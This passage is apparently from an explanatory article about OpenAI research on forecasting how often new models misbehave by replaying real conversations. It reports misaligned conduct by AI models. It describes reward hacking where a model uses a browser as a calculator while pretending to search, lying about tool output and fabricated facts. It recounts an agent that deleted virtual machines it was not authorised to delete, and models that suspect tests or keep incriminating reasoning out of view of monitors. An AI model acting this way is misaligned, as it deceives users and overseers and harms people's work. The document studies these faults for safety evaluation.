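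4. The researchers add any new kinds to the taxonomy, freeze the LLM judge's instructions and measure how often each fault occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same judge on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose the researchers draw the woman's third message about her brother, the one about the bank form. The new model receives everything she has written so far and the old model's first two replies, then writes its own reply. Because the message comes from a sampled conversation, the researchers didn't have to invent a test about a family quarrel. They also freeze the judge's instructions before the release, so a change in their standards can't be mistaken for a change in the chatbot.

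Replayed conversations also give a model few clues that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when classifying conversations as tests or real traffic, labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the items in every type of conventional test, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they reply. A judge running on GPT-5 checked the conversations for 20 kinds of fault. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to be working in the background.

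The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving their software. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the held-out results until the next day.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the replays with two simpler ways of forecasting. One was to use OpenAI's existing test of hard prompts, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that every fault would stay as common as it was in the previous model.

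Hard prompts and replays can both indicate whether a fault is about to become more or less common. In the categories that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next. The replays predicted the direction of 12 of these changes correctly, and the hard prompts predicted 7.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any prompt in that category, so the test could only predict a tie. Excluding extremism, the replays were right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 times. The three extremism misses still count against the hard prompts, because a test that every model passes is a poor guide to trends, but they all have the same cause.

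The opening summary of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 12 out of 13 as 92% but doesn't mention that the figure covers only large changes. Nobody knows before a release which changes will be large. With small changes included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. A manager would probably want to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. Going by the published rates, 12 of the 27 replay forecasts predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5, and 10 of those 12 had the right direction.

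The replays also gave an estimated rate for each fault. These estimates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be estimated as 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly.

A correlation that high is easy to get because some faults are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

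The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
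| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To compare the methods overall, the researchers gave each forecast a penalty that grows as the observed count becomes more surprising:

penalty = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Here *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of faults found in *N* replies. Overall, the replays were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. They had a lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average penalty was slightly higher.

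A few common faults largely determine that average. The replays correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but their forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking were badly wrong. Excluding fabricated facts, the replays would have had the better average. The researchers originally entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the number turned a small average advantage for the replays into a small disadvantage.

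Assuming that failure rates won't change works well because most don't change much, but it can never predict an increase. The replays came closer to the observed rate than this assumption did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier categories.

The researchers had to convert scores on hard prompts into rates, using the relationship between scores and failure rates in real traffic for three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about non-violent crime, which converted to a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, and the replay forecast was 12.0.

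Replays were more accurate than converted hard-prompt scores in 6 of 9 categories. If the two methods were equally good, an average advantage as large as the replays' would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the results. In the forecasts made before the release, the replays had a smaller advantage, which would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

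### The calculator that looked like a search

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that was not in the taxonomy. It sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. For example, if a user asks what four train tickets to Leeds will cost, the model may only multiply a guessed fare by four, but the user may think the answer comes from current fares because the model appears to have searched the web.

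Williams and colleagues call this *calculator hacking* and classify it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, so reading GPT-5's conversations would not have revealed it. But when the researchers had GPT-5.1 write new replies in old conversations, the fault appeared. They found that their automated audit would have caught it before the release.

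This is the best evidence that replays can reveal unknown faults, but it was a fairly easy case. The researchers ran the test in hindsight, and calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of fault, so calculator hacking is the only known case that could test whether the method finds them.

Calculator hacking was then added to the taxonomy, and its forecast was the worst. The replays predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In 700,000 replies, that means about 246 cases instead of about 12. The rate had roughly tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but anyone who compared that earlier rate with the forecast would have concluded that OpenAI had nearly eliminated the fault.

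An audit needs only enough examples of a fault to recognise it, but a forecast needs the fault to appear as often as it will in real use. A test setting that suppresses most cases can therefore still be good enough for an audit.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported seeing no calculator hacking when it simulated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had improved its software since the GPT-5.4 forecast, but the error in that forecast was so large that the new result is only modestly reassuring.

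### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test setting differs from the live product or because people's conversations have changed. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations matched real use, so any difference between the replayed and live failure rates came from the test setting or from chance. They measured the effect of changed conversations by comparing this replay with the one that used GPT-5.2's conversations.

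The two errors can partly cancel out. Suppose the true rate of a fault is 20 per 100,000. Replaying the model's own conversations gives 10, because the test setting suppresses half of the cases. Replaying older conversations gives 15, because people used to ask more of the questions that cause the fault. The forecast is off by a factor of only 1.33, although the test setting is off by a factor of 2 and the conversations by 1.5. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that the test setting is faithful.

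For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the test setting. If the setting had matched the live product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed this. Errors like this are preferable to errors caused by changes in what people ask, because engineers can reduce them by making the test more realistic.

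Changes in conversations over time still matter. The researchers based the GPT-5.4 forecast on prefixes from December and January and checked it against traffic from mid-March. In weekly data from earlier releases, the rate of a typical fault varied more within a release than between consecutive releases. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but the variation still suggests that a company should replay its most recent conversations.

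By the time of GPT-5.6, the test setting had improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures leave out the effect of changes in the conversations, so they don't show how accurate the GPT-5.6 forecasts will be.

Nobody can fairly check the forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI made them by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations, but then changed its software so much that the later measurements weren't comparable. The company says it will make such checks a priority. It could keep the old software running alongside the new version until it has checked the last set of forecasts.

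### Replaying work that uses tools

A chatbot's reply is only text, but a coding agent also edits files, runs programs and contacts other systems, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. The researchers can't let an unreleased model repeat that work on live systems, because it might cause the harms they want to forecast, such as deleting data or leaking secrets.

The researchers had a second language model invent plausible tool responses. In a test with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, a judge compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge was fooled 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge was fooled 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected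 from guessing.

OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation indicated that seriously unwanted actions would be more frequent with the new model than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. This is useful support for the forecast, but OpenAI's employees use coding agents differently from most customers.

OpenAI also published short descriptions of what its monitor found in employees' real use. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). It couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. Engineers could not learn from a failure rate alone that the model treated permission to delete one thing as permission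 to delete something similar.

### What only hard prompts can find

Suppose that a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in a million replayed conversations is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

A company would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. OpenAI says it can't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that stratified sampling could lower this limit, but it would help only if the company had some idea of which conversations were risky.

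Testing with hard prompts doesn't depend on a failure happening to appear in the sampled conversations. Testers can ask a model in many different ways to help plan an attack, and for the worst harms a company needs to know whether the model can fail at all.

Replays and hard prompts can disagree without either being wrong. On hard prompts about gore, the share of acceptable replies fell from 80% for GPT-5.5 to 71% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The replays showed no significant change in disallowed content except in two other categories, sexual content and mental health. They forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, although the hard-prompt score for that category barely moved. A model can get worse at handling extreme requests that few people make, or slightly worse at ordinary requests that the hard prompts leave out. (Some of the forecast changes may also be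 chance, since OpenAI used a lenient threshold and did not adjust for testing many categories at once.)

Old conversations are also a poor guide to what people will ask of a model with new abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited use by employees, it failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned those failures into new tests. Few people would have given long tasks to an older model that couldn't do them, so replaying that model's traffic probably would not have revealed the same failures.

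Invented tests can miss serious faults too. Anthropic admits that its auditing before release missed some severely misaligned behaviour, which it discovered later. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can complete only by breaking the rules.

### One reply at a time

The new model writes only one reply to each prefix, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If the sampled prefix ends with the woman's sixth message, it contains five replies from the old model, most of them increasingly hostile to her brother. The new model might continue in the same tone, although it would have told her at the start that she had too little evidence if it had handled the whole conversation. The replay would then make the new model look worse than it is.

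The method can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the new model becomes slightly more certain with every reply. A single reply shows only one small increase, which may be too small for a judge to flag, and the user never gets to react to it.

OpenAI simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in its estimates. This is some evidence that one turn is enough for the faults it tracks. But the judge labelled only the last reply of each conversation, so the study provides little evidence about harm that is only visible across several replies.

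Of the tracked faults, emotional reliance seems the most likely to develop over time, and it was three times as common with GPT-5.4 as the replays had forecast. Replaying only a single turn may have contributed to this error, and so may differences between the test setting and real use.

### When the forecast and the check share a judge

The same judge produces the forecast and the rate observed after release. This makes the comparison fair, but the judge's mistakes can appear in both numbers. A match between them is therefore evidence that the replay resembles real use, but not that the judge is right. Suppose a fault occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, and the judge catches all 10 but also flags 100 harmless replies. The forecast and the observed rate will both be about 110 per 100,000, so the forecast will seem perfect even though both figures are eleven times the true rate.

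As in Fiedler's exam study, a judge that makes different mistakes with different models can even get the direction of a change wrong. For GPT-5.5, the replays showed increases in pretending to be human and in overconfident answers. OpenAI thought the judge might be raising more false alarms for the new model, and planned to investigate. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objected that a company has to assume the worst about a flaw in its evaluation until it has time to investigate. That seems the safer rule, because reading a few dozen flagged replies from each model would be quick compared with training and testing a new one.

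Judges also depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI counts a false statement as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model did not believe it. A model that stopped writing down such doubts would score better without becoming more honest.

In September 2026, OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a gap too large to be chance. But the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI's other tests had shown that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. The monitor may therefore have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour.

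Astra's reasoning also suggested that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Replays may therefore be losing their advantage in avoiding such suspicion, at least for coding. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that expressed suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, but it can't rule out an effect from suspicion that didn't appear in the reasoning.

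### Forecasting from public conversations

Williams and colleagues tested how well WildChat, a public collection of conversations that anyone can replay, could substitute for ChatGPT's private conversations, which only OpenAI can replay. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, and compared the fault rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

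The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a given fault less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to tell a fault that affects 1 reply in 1,000 from one that affects 1 in 100,000, but should not rely on it to choose between two similar models.

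Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is closer than one might expect, since WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and in 3% of the conversations they sampled, the user wrote only a greeting.

Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for faults connected with tools and longer tasks as for other faults. Even so, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the WildChat replays about as often as it had in real use. An outside group with early access to the model and a record of its tool calls might have found the fault before the public did.

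Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, so the researchers also tried hiding it from the judge. Williams and colleagues report that the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which could be chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning worsened forecasts of concealed uncertainty the most. That makes sense, because a reader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model had doubts.

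Researchers can also use WildChat to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to label whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. The order was the same for 53 of the 55 pairs of models that appeared in both rankings.

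The agreement is surprising, because Petri tests for dangerous behaviour such as deception, while WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that models with more everyday faults may also have more dangerous ones, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults too. The second explanation would make the score less useful for judging the risk of a catastrophe. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

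The error of 2.44 applies only to OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models. It may be a worse guide to a chatbot whose users have different habits. Outsiders can read all of WildChat, but it isn't traffic from the chatbot they want to assess. Anthropic's research pilot gave outsiders results from real traffic without letting them read the conversations. If other companies published the real rates of a few clearly defined faults, outsiders could work out how far off WildChat forecasts are for those companies' models without seeing anyone's private messages.
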